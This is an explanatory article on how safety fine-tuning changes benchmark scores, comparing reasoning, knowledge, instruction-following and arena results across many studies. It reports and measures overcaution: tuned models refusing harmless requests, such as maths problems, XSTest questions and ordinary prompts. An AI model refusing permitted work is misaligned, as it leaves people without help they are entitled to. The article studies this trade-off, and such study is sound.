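# How safety fine-tuning affects benchmark scores: why some abilities hold while harder reasoning and instruction-following fall

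## What is the claim, and what do MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K and arena scores measure?

Before releasing a large language model, developers usually train it further to refuse harmful requests, resist jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a refusal) and stop agreeing with users who are wrong. This is called safety fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model sometimes solves fewer maths problems or ignores more of a user's formatting instructions, even though the safety data had nothing to do with maths or formatting.

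According to a common account, safety fine-tuning leaves scores steady on skills the model has mastered but lowers them on harder reasoning and detailed instruction-following. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found roughly this pattern when they had AI agents devise safety training against ten failures such as deception and sycophancy. Scores on general knowledge and school arithmetic mostly held, while instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, though each fall was within the margin of error. In the four small models tested in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), general-knowledge scores changed by only −3.15 to +0.69 points after safety training. Training on other kinds of data can also lower scores unevenly. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a model on preferences about financial filings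 and found that its score held on one task but fell 30 points on another.

### From pretraining to safety fine-tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers and, for reasoning models, problems whose solutions a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this last training signal a verifiable reward, meaning that a simple deterministic function gives the score, whereas other methods use a second model's judgement. A reasoning model also writes a reasoning trace, text in which it works on the problem before it answers.

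Safety fine-tuning starts from this finished model, called the parent model. Safety training is easier to separate from earlier training in research than in industry. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the production of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, as reasoning training followed by safety training, and says that this simplifies the real process. DeepSeek's own report describes a late stage of reinforcement learning that aims to make the model helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. Comparing scores before and after such a stage would mix the effect of the safety data with the effect of more reasoning practice.

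The simplest form of safety fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to reproduce the refusals token by token. For a reasoning model, they also have to decide what reasoning trace should come before the refusal. Huang and colleagues compared their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which a short fixed trace precedes each refusal, with a sample from an existing dataset, SafeChain, which has long traces.

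Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Its most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a rule or a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the reward model is trained on human comparisons of responses, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

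Consistency training doesn't require anyone to write the right response. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) let the model answer a plain prompt, then wrapped the prompt in a jailbreak or added a user's mistaken opinion, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. A second version trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the plain one. The targets in the first version are on-policy, meaning they are sampled from the model being trained. Reusing responses from an older, weaker model avoids generating new ones, but Irpan and colleagues argue that this can lower a newer model's abilities towards the older model's level.

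### The safety tax

The safety tax on a benchmark is a subtraction:

safety tax = parent model's score − safety-tuned model's score

The tax is measured in percentage points, and both models must be tested on the same items with the same prompts and scoring rule. The tax is positive if the score fell and negative if it rose.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) contains nearly the same formula, except that the first term is the pretrained model's score. The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of the result. Huang and colleagues worked with an instruction-tuned model that scored 40.4% on the science benchmark GPQA. Reasoning training had raised its score to 58.6%, and safety fine-tuning on SafeChain then lowered it to 51.5%. The tax is 7.1 points relative to the reasoning-trained model, but the same run looks like a gain of 11.1 points relative to the original instruction-tuned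 model.

Older texts call this loss of performance an "alignment tax". According to Wiktionary, the term first appears in a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The definition in LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry also includes extra developer time and compute.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used "alignment tax" for the loss of ability caused by a prompt, with no safety fine-tuning involved. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, meant to bring out helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On tests of abilities such as writing code, large models did about as well with the prompt as without it, while small ones generally did worse. A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*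 (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that presented InstructGPT, applied the term to training. It counted performance degradations that come with alignment as a tax, "an additional cost for aligning the model". Ouyang and colleagues worried that developers would not adopt a technique with a high tax, and judged RLHF to be a low-tax technique. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats "alignment tax" and "safety tax" as names for one family of trade-offs, and cautions against assuming that a loss of utility is unavoidable.

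Subtraction tells you how much a model lost and nothing about why one task lost more than another. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a definition that would. Suppose that safety corresponds to a direction v in the space of the model's internal activations, and that each capability i corresponds to a direction cᵢ, with all directions of length one. The tax rate of capability i is then

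τᵢ = (v · cᵢ)²

which is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. On this picture tasks pay different rates because they sit at different angles to safety, and how well the model has mastered them does not enter the formula. Young derives all this from assumptions about how models represent concepts, and presents earlier experiments as consistent with the theory, not as evidence for it.

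Young also cites Huang and colleagues for the finding that reasoning degrades more than other capabilities. Their main experiments cannot support this, because all three capability tests they ran (AIME, GPQA and MATH-500) measure reasoning. A comparison would require testing reasoning and other capabilities on the same tuned model.

### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | Items | Form of answer | Floor (score by guessing) | Scoring |
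|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects | One of four options | 25% | Share correct |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 questions | One of four options | 25% | Share correct |
| GSM8K | 1,319 test problems | A number | About 0% | Match on the final number |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems | A number or expression | About 0% | Equivalence to a reference answer |
| AIME | 15 problems per exam, two exams a year | A whole number from 0 to 999 | About 0.1% | Exact match |
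| IFEval | 541 prompts | Free text | Low, but above 0% | A program checks each instruction |
| Arena-style tests | Open-ended in live arenas; 500 prompts in the first Arena-Hard | Free text | None | A person or a model picks the better of two responses |

MMLU tests exam knowledge, from school subjects up to professional law and medicine. An invented question in its style is "Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver, (B) pancreas, (C) spleen, (D) kidney." The test can be scored without the model writing an answer. Chen and colleagues present the question and its options as raw text, compare the scores the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token, and count the item as correct if the right letter scores highest.

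GPQA Diamond has the same four-option format, with graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its compilers kept questions that experts in the field answered correctly but most skilled outsiders got wrong, even with web access. Here is an invented example: "How much energy does it take to remove a muon from the ground state of an otherwise bare helium-4 nucleus? (A) 54 eV, (B) 2.7 keV, (C) 11 keV, (D) 22 keV." To reach the correct answer, (C), a solver has to account for both the muon's mass, about 207 times the electron's, and the nucleus's charge, twice that of a proton.

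GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, such as "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, drops 9 rolls and sells the rest in bags of 7. How many bags does she sell?" The answer is nine. Each step is easy, but chaining them is difficult. Chen and colleagues let the model write out its working and took the last number in the text as its answer. They found that small models' accuracy collapsed when they had to give only the answer.

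The problems in MATH-500 come from school mathematics competitions and range from routine to difficult. One might be "How many positive divisors of 360 are multiples of 6?" (12). AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students, and researchers usually give a model both of a year's exams. A problem in its style is "Find the remainder when 7²⁰²⁶ is divided by 1000" (649), though most real ones are considerably harder. The two exams have 30 problems in total, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points. This makes AIME a noisy measure of all but large drops caused by safety fine-tuning.

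IFEval tests whether a response obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as "Invite your colleagues to lunch in fewer than 60 words and without using a comma." Under the strictest rule, which Chen and colleagues use, a response earns credit only if it satisfies every instruction in the prompt. The quality of the invitation doesn't affect the score. Because many short notes contain no comma, a model that ignores the instructions can still pass some prompts by luck and score slightly above zero.

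Arena-style tests come closest to ordinary use. In live versions such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A rating then summarises each model's wins and losses. Offline versions such as Arena-Hard use a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge. A typical request might be "Explain to my grandmother why her phone battery drains faster in winter, and what she can do about it." There is no reference answer, so the score reflects tone, length and layout as well as correctness. The score is also relative, so it can fall because a model's opponents improved.

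When a model's MMLU score holds after safety fine-tuning and its AIME score drops, the difference may come from the difficulty of the questions or from the form of the answer. MMLU, as Chen and colleagues score it, depends on a single token, while an AIME problem can require a reasoning trace of thousands. If safety fine-tuning on brief refusals made a model answer briefly in general, its AIME score could fall and its MMLU score hold without any change in the mathematics it knows. Over-refusal, declining a harmless request, has the same effect. A model that refuses a GSM8K problem gets no credit for it, but it can't refuse on a test that only compares four letters.

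### A benchmark is saturated only for a particular model

A benchmark can be saturated for one model, meaning that the model already scores close to the maximum, and too hard for another. Open models with seven or eight billion parameters have often scored around 30% on GPQA, a few points above guessing, while the strongest current models answer the great majority of GPQA Diamond questions correctly. Results from 2024 or 2025 that rely on GPQA as the hard test in the set therefore do not carry over to the strongest models.

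Some models fail almost every problem in GSM8K, even though it has a reputation as an easy benchmark. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports scores for Gemma-2b-it, a Google model with two billion parameters, before and after safety fine-tuning. The parent model got 0.83% on GSM8K, which is eleven problems out of 1,319, and the tuned model got 1.36%. The paper uses this as part of its evidence that tuning caused no significant loss. But the parent model's score could have fallen by at most 0.83 points, so GSM8K could not have shown a large loss. Its MMLU score of 36% left only a little more room to fall, since guessing would get about 25%.

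Whether a test is "mastered" or "hard" depends on the model. s1.1-32B, the parent model in Huang and colleagues' main experiment, scored 91.6% on MATH-500, 58.6% on GPQA and 40% on the 2024 AIME. If mastery protects a skill, the MATH-500 score should have been the least likely to fall, but it dropped to 48.8% after training on DirectRefusal.

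## Which exam and maths scores fall after safety fine-tuning?

The first measurements suggested that the losses were limited to small models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of several sizes on human comparisons of responses. The smaller models got worse on a wide range of language tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did about as well as before or slightly better. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise found no loss on the multiple-choice parts of its exams, where GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Lin and colleagues found losses in reading comprehension, translation and commonsense questions, but most of their experiments used a model with only three billion parameters.

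These figures are weak evidence about the effect of safety training alone. RLHF also rewarded helpful answers, and that training could make up for ability lost elsewhere. An average over dozens of exams can stay level even if one skill drops sharply. The figures also exclude reasoning models, whose maths scores depend on long reasoning traces that further training can disrupt.

### Refusal training on a reasoning model

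Huang and colleagues took a finished reasoning model and trained it further only on refusals. Their main starting model, s1.1-32B, is a version of Qwen-32B-instruct with extra reasoning training. They updated all its weights in five passes over 1,000 safety examples, which took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight H200 GPUs.

In DirectRefusal, every reasoning trace is the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a polite refusal. SafeChain traces are several paragraphs long. For example, the trace for a request for classified details of FBI investigations covers the user's possible motives, the law and the potential harm before ending in a refusal. To measure safety, Huang and colleagues gave each model 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers.

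| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, the parent | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Parent after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Parent after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

After fine-tuning on SafeChain, scores fell more on harder benchmarks, as the common account predicts. MATH-500, where the parent model was already near the maximum score, fell by 4.2 points, GPQA by 7.1, and AIME by 10, or three problems. After fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, MATH-500 fell the most, by 42.8 points, compared with 26.7 for AIME and 23.2 for GPQA.

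MATH-500 may have fallen further because the parent's score there was higher to begin with. DirectRefusal removed 47% of the MATH-500 score, compared with 67% of the AIME score and 69% of the parent's 33.6-point margin above guessing on GPQA. MATH-500, the test the parent had mastered, therefore held up best by share lost, but it again did worst on the log-odds scale. Either way, the account gives no reason to expect that a model which solves nine in ten competition problems will fail more than half of them after ten minutes of training on refusals.

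DirectRefusal also pushed the model below Qwen-32B-instruct on all three tests. The gap on AIME is a single problem, but on MATH-500 it is 16.4 points. If safety training had only undone the reasoning training, the MATH-500 score would have returned to about 65%, so something else must also have gone wrong, possibly over-refusal on maths problems.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, testing only GPQA. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, fell from 55.6% to 40.4% after fine-tuning on DirectRefusal. With SafeChain it fell only to 54.5%, a difference of two questions. LIMO32B fell from 49.5% to 34.8% with DirectRefusal and to 41.4% with SafeChain.

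The safety results for these two models were less even. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3% in the DeepSeek model and from 29.5% to 1.2% in LIMO32B. SafeChain cut the DeepSeek model's rate only to 42.1%, and LIMO32B's rose slightly, to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when models are trained for one and then the other. LIMO32B's SafeChain result doesn't fit that conclusion well, because the model answered 16 fewer GPQA questions correctly and became no safer. The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

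### Training that cost little

*SafeChain* (2025) introduced the long-trace dataset as a way to make reasoning models safer while preserving their reasoning, and tested it on distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues say that the paper also reports gains on some reasoning benchmarks, and that their own experiments contradict those gains.

The two results don't refute each other, because the starting models and the amount of data both differed. A DeepSeek-R1 model wrote the SafeChain traces, and the models in the original tests had learned from R1's output, so the safety data already looked much like their own writing. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this similarity is why their DeepSeek model lost only two questions. They also used only 1,000 of the dataset's roughly 40,000 examples, all of them harmful requests in plain wording.

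SafeChain may lower benchmark scores so little because it does little to make R1-type models safer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety datasets on a distilled R1 model. Before any safety training, the model gave safe responses to 51.7% of harmful prompts, averaged over two tests. SafeChain raised this to 59.3%. STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples in which the model reasons about safety policy before it responds, raised it to 94.3%.

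Circuit breakers are a better example of large safety gains with little loss in benchmark scores. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained on a model's internal activations instead of its words. On harmful text, the training pushes the activations away from the direction they had in the original model, so that a harmful response breaks down partway. On ordinary conversations, it penalises any change in the activations. Zou and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, and stopped after 150 steps, about 20 minutes on a single GPU.

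After safety fine-tuning, the average success rate of jailbreaks and other attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Its exam and maths scores barely changed, with MMLU (exam questions) going from 65.6% to 65.0% and GSM8K (maths word problems) from 78.6% to 78.5%. The model refused more ordinary user requests, 6.2% compared with 2.2% before, but evidently did not refuse more arithmetic problems.

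Zou and colleagues treated Mistral-7B-Instruct in the same way. Its score on GSM8K, the lowest of its six test scores, rose from 42.9% to 44.1%. The largest drop, from 84.8% to 82.6%, was on its highest-scoring test, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. HellaSwag also fell furthest in Llama-3-8B, by 1.8 points. These changes are small, but they run opposite to the common account that harder reasoning suffers most. None of the six tests is as hard as GPQA or AIME, so a loss confined to very hard problems would not have appeared.

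In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model that solved 93% of 200 competition maths problems before safety training. Their method, ESPG, doesn't use gradients. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores their responses for safety and helpfulness, and moves the model towards the copies that did well. A further term pulls the weights back towards those of the original model. Training on 30 prompts, half of them harmless, reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer maths problem.

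For comparison, Latif and colleagues trained the same parent with the same reward using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Like LIMO32B, that model lost ability without becoming measurably safer, solving ten fewer problems while its unsafe rate barely changed, at 15.2%. The comparison doesn't show that GRPO is the worse algorithm, because the GRPO run used 1,000 prompts and a different training budget, and each method had only one run.

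*ThinkSafe* (2026) likewise reports safety gains on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, using safety data that the model generated itself. The model's reasoning was comparable to that of a version trained with GRPO, but this result compares two safety methods and doesn't show how much reasoning ability, if any, the model lost relative to the original.

### Easy and hard tests on the same model

Two studies from 2026 ran easy and hard tests on the same tuned models. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the DirectRefusal experiment with GSM8K added. They also trained a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal, on STAR-1 and on R1-ACT, where each reasoning trace starts with a judgement of whether the request is harmful. In one variant, the model rephrased the DirectRefusal examples in its own words and was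 then trained on the rephrased versions with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA.

Sun and colleagues tested six safety methods on three sizes of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, using MMLU as their broad test. STAR-1 uses supervised fine-tuning. Alpha-Align and TARS are reinforcement-learning methods designed for safety. PPO and GRPO are general-purpose algorithms, which the researchers ran with a reward for safe responses. The sixth method, SAVeR², is their own.

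The table gives the score before and after safety training for a selection of these runs.

| Study | Parent model | Safety training | MMLU or GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA or AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | GSM8K 94.1 → 58.1 | 92.6 → 74.4 | GPQA 60.1 → 35.4; AIME 26.7 → 20.0 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | GSM8K 81.0 → 26.6 | 81.4 → 10.2 | GPQA 39.9 → 25.8 |
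| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | GSM8K 81.0 → 66.3 | 81.4 → 54.3 | GPQA 39.9 → 31.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | GSM8K 81.0 → 35.2 | 81.4 → 20.0 | GPQA 39.9 → 24.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rephrased, QLoRA | GSM8K 81.0 → 82.9 | 81.4 → 80.8 | GPQA 39.9 → 44.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Alpha-Align | MMLU 41.4 → 43.5 | 79.8 → 78.2 | AIME 30.0 → 16.7 |
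| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Alpha-Align | MMLU 48.6 → 48.4 | 92.8 → 88.6 | AIME 56.7 → 46.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | MMLU 48.6 → 43.9 | 92.8 → 90.4 | AIME 56.7 → 53.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Alpha-Align | MMLU 67.7 → 51.1 | 94.0 → 90.8 | AIME 66.7 → 56.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | PPO | MMLU 67.7 → 69.6 | 94.0 → 92.4 | AIME 66.7 → 60.0 |

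The first row fits the common account least well. s1.1-32B had solved nearly all of GSM8K before safety fine-tuning, but its score there fell by 36 points, more than any other score. Its score on AIME, the hardest of the four benchmarks, fell by 6.7 points, or two problems.

This row also shows how much the size of the loss can vary. Xie and colleagues used the same dataset and parent model as Huang and colleagues, and listed matching training settings. Both tuned models scored 35.4% on GPQA, but on MATH-500 Xie's scored 74.4% and Huang's 48.8%. The parent's AIME score also differed, at 26.7% in one study and 40% in the other. Xie and colleagues stopped every response after 5,000 tokens, which may well have lowered the parent's AIME score, but a stricter limit can't explain a higher MATH-500 score. MATH-500 scores fell after tuning in both studies, but the size of the fall is uncertain by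 about 25 points.

The s1.1-7B results fit the account better. Before safety fine-tuning, the model scored almost the same on GSM8K (81.0%) and MATH-500 (81.4%), so neither test had more room to fall. All three unmodified datasets lowered MATH-500 more than GSM8K: by 71 points against 54 with DirectRefusal, 27 against 15 with STAR-1, and 61 against 46 with R1-ACT. In this model, competition problems seem more fragile than arithmetic, even from an almost equal starting score. GPQA lost fewer points than either test, but two of its three scores ended within a point of the 25% floor, so they had little room to fall further.

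Lost knowledge can't explain some of these drops. Xie and colleagues also ran MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, on which a model that knew nothing would still score about 10% by guessing. After R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3%. Some of its responses must therefore have contained no answer that the scoring could accept, because the model refused, ran out of tokens or wrote something in the wrong form.

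Refusals probably explain part of the drop in scores after DirectRefusal training. Xie and colleagues tested s1.1-7B on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. The model answered all of them before safety training and only about half afterwards. Its responses often repeated the stock sentence from the training data. GSM8K's word problems sound far less dangerous than XSTest questions, so the model presumably refused fewer of them, but even a modest refusal rate would lower a score that started near the top.

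The distilled DeepSeek models lost much less. Alpha-Align's result on the 7B model closely fits the common account: MMLU fell 0.2 points, MATH-500 fell 4.2 and AIME fell 10, or three problems. On the 14B model, the same method again lowered AIME by three problems, but MMLU fell 16.6 points, or about 2,300 questions. Testing only one of the two models would therefore have given a misleading picture of how safety training affects general knowledge.

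Across six methods and three sizes, AIME did worse than MMLU in eight of 18 cases, no more often than expected by chance, and worse than MATH-500 in eleven. The comparison with MATH-500 is fairer because both tests require worked solutions to maths problems, but several of these cases would change if one AIME problem were scored differently.

Sun and colleagues' two programming tests offer another comparison between tasks of the same form. The 7B parent model passed 89.6% of HumanEval, which involves writing short functions, and 39.8% of LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems. All six methods lowered the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score, by between 3.6 and 10.2 points. Changes on HumanEval ranged from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 0.6, and with four of the six methods the LiveCodeBench score clearly fell further. On the 14B model, however, STAR-1 lowered the HumanEval score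 more, by 8.5 points compared with 4.2 on LiveCodeBench.

Even SAVeR², which Sun and colleagues say effectively eliminates the safety tax, lowered the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score by six points. The method adds maths, programming and general problems to the safety data, and removes the part of each safety update that would work against reasoning. Sun and colleagues also used it to train the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. That drop is small, but it is a poor guide to the effect of safety data alone, because the training also included reasoning problems.

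Before safety fine-tuning, the 7B model got less than half of MMLU right but solved 93% of MATH-500, so MMLU was the harder test for it. If scores fall more on harder tests, as is commonly thought, MATH-500 should have held up better, and it did. Across the twelve runs on the 7B and 14B models, MATH-500 scores changed by between −5.4 and +0.3 points, and MMLU scores by between −16.6 and +1.9.

Models that had mastered competition maths therefore kept their scores in Sun and colleagues' study, but not in Huang and colleagues' or Xie and colleagues'. The choice of safety data can't fully explain the difference, because both 2026 studies used STAR-1. Fine-tuning on it lowered the MATH-500 score of s1.1-7B by 27 points and that of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by only 2.4, and it made both models much safer.

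The severity of the damage could explain most of these scores, but not the drop in GSM8K on s1.1-32B. Mild damage would first affect problems the model can barely solve and leave a nearly saturated score almost unchanged, while severe damage would lower every score. Huang and colleagues' results from fine-tuning one model on two datasets fit this pattern. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered the MATH-500 score a little and the AIME score more, while fine-tuning on DirectRefusal greatly lowered the scores on all three tests. If severity were the only factor, arithmetic would fall last and least. But on s1.1-32B, GSM8K fell twice as far as MATH-500 from a slightly higher starting score, which no ranking of skills by difficulty or mastery would predict.

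## How do instruction-following and arena-style scores respond?

IFEval and arena-style scores depend on how a response is written as well as on what the model knows, so both can fall while MMLU scores hold steady.

### One missed instruction fails the whole response

IFEval's all-or-nothing rule magnifies small declines in instruction-following. If a model follows each instruction with probability q, independently of the others, its score on prompts with k instructions is qᵏ. With three instructions per prompt, a fall in q from 95% to 90% lowers the score from 85.7% to 72.9%, a loss of nearly 13 points. The effect is smaller in practice because failures tend to cluster in the same responses. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a maths problem, so it can explain why IFEval would fall further than MMLU, but not why it would fall further than GSM8K.

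The largest measured losses come from training unrelated to safety. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were trained from. Eight were trained on maths solutions, eight on programming tasks, and three on estimating the nutrients in a described meal. Average IFEval scores fell from 71.3% to 52.7% in the maths models and from 75.0% to 45.1% in the programming models.

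MathIF measures mathematical reasoning and instruction-following in the same response. Each prompt contains a maths problem and a formatting instruction, such as writing only in lower case. After maths training, the share of correct answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, while the strict score for following the formatting instructions fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. In one case, a model found the right remainder of a polynomial division but called it R, which broke the lower-case rule.

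Tang and colleagues report an average loss of 33.2 points on general abilities across eleven results. Two of these, from the nutrition models, are losses of about 75 points each, and without them the average loss is 23.7 points. The nutrition models had trained only on English descriptions, and afterwards they almost never replied in the language of a non-English query. They also often failed to notice that an input was not about food, and one gave a carbohydrate figure for "Hello, world!" They noticed such inputs 22.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for their parent models.

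These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are less likely to lose skills they are already good at. Before programming training, the parent models scored 95.9% on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, and 77.0% on ACPBench, a planning test. The training lowered the CoQA score by 33.7 points and the ACPBench score by 11.1.

Yuan found a similar collapse of a nearly mastered skill in a small model trained with DPO on preferences about financial filings. The study excludes safety and refusal tasks. It measured three skills, with 160 test items each, and averaged the results over eight training runs.

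| Task | What the model must write | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A company's ticker symbol, the section of the filing and its date, in a fixed structure | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| JSON output | A call to a software tool, with the tool's name and its inputs, in the JSON data format | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five labels for the type of query, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE, and nothing else | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

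Most of the preference pairs favoured analytical responses of about 200 words. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its output, a bare label, is least like those responses, but doesn't claim that three tasks are enough to show this. Extraction held even though the preference data contained no extraction examples either.

By the end of training, 25.8% of responses contained a valid but wrong label and 10.6% contained no valid label, so a change of format doesn't account for most of the routing errors. Halfway through, 19.6% had contained no valid label, and many of these used invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2.

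Yuan's extraction results also show how a strict scoring rule can make accuracy appear to fall when the ability hasn't declined. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching. The models had begun to write "1" where the reference answer said "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% when the scoring treated the two as equal.

### Default behaviour drifts more than instruction-following

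Unlike those two studies, *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compares instruction-following with a wide range of other abilities. It uses 28 benchmarks and seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models for legal or medical work, again not for safety, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or one after the other.

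CapTrack sorts abilities into three groups:

- **What a model can do** when prompted well, which includes knowledge, reasoning, and coping with rephrased questions or other languages.
- **What it does by default**, such as whether it attempts a request, how much it covers, how long its responses are and how it formats them.
- **How it carries out a protocol**, which includes obeying instructions, keeping to an output format, using tools and remembering commitments from earlier in a conversation.

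Default behaviour drifted most, along with the "can do" tests of other languages and unfamiliar kinds of question, while protocol was more stable. CapTrack reports each change as a percentage of the parent's score, so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as −10%. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, the measure of response length fell by 39.3% in the Gemma models and 35.8% in the Llama models. Willingness to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 54.9% in the Gemma models because they refused more often.

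Instruction-following fell by 13.5% in Llama, 2.9% in Gemma and 2.1% in Qwen. The knowledge and skills score, which includes school maths and programming, fell less than instruction-following in Llama (4.3%) but more in Gemma (11.3%). The training method mattered more than the type of ability. Under matched conditions, average scores fell by 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning and 2.7% with DPO.

Some of this drift is harmless, since a lawyer may prefer shorter responses. The results also may not apply directly to safety training, because DPO in this study made the models slightly less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

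The most direct evidence of how safety training affects IFEval scores still comes from Chen and colleagues, who found ten small falls, each within the margin of error. If the ten cases were independent, all ten would fall by chance about once in a thousand tries. But they all used the same test prompts, so the probability of ten chance falls is higher than that.

### How arena-style scoring works

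Length, coverage, formatting and willingness to answer all affect which of two responses a reader prefers, so arena-style tests are sensitive to the default behaviour that drifted most in CapTrack. The votes of visitors or judge models go into a rating, usually on the scale that chess players use. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

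with a tie counting as half a win. Only the difference between the ratings matters. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

If safety fine-tuning leaves a model's arena score 20 points below its parent's, the tuned model would win 1/(1 + 10^(20/400)), or 47.1%, of comparisons with the parent. That is about three fewer wins per hundred than an unchanged model would get. A test with 500 prompts would often miss this difference, because chance alone moves the win rate by up to 4.4 percentage points either way in 95% of tests.

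A head-to-head comparison between a fine-tuned model and its parent can't be saturated. Two copies of the same model would each win half the time, however capable they are, so the score starts at 50% and can move in either direction. The prompts still have to be hard, because if both models answer every prompt correctly, the votes will depend on style and won't show a loss of ability on harder problems.

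### Refusals count as losses

A tuned model can lose a head-to-head comparison with its parent even if every answer it gives is as good as before. Suppose it refuses 3% of harmless prompts, the parent answers them all, and voters count each refusal as a loss. The tuned model wins half of the remaining 97%, or 48.5% overall, so the refusals alone put its rating about 10 points below the parent's.

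If the parent also refuses some prompts, and two refusals count as a tie, the win rate becomes

50% − (tuned model's refusal rate − parent's refusal rate) / 2

The circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, compared with 2.2% for its parent model. By this formula, it would win 48.0% of comparisons with its parent and lose about 14 rating points.

Counting every refusal as a loss roughly matches how people react. In the user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers. Adding an explanation to occasional refusals raised the average satisfaction rating from 1.23 to 1.91, so a well-explained refusal might lose slightly less often.

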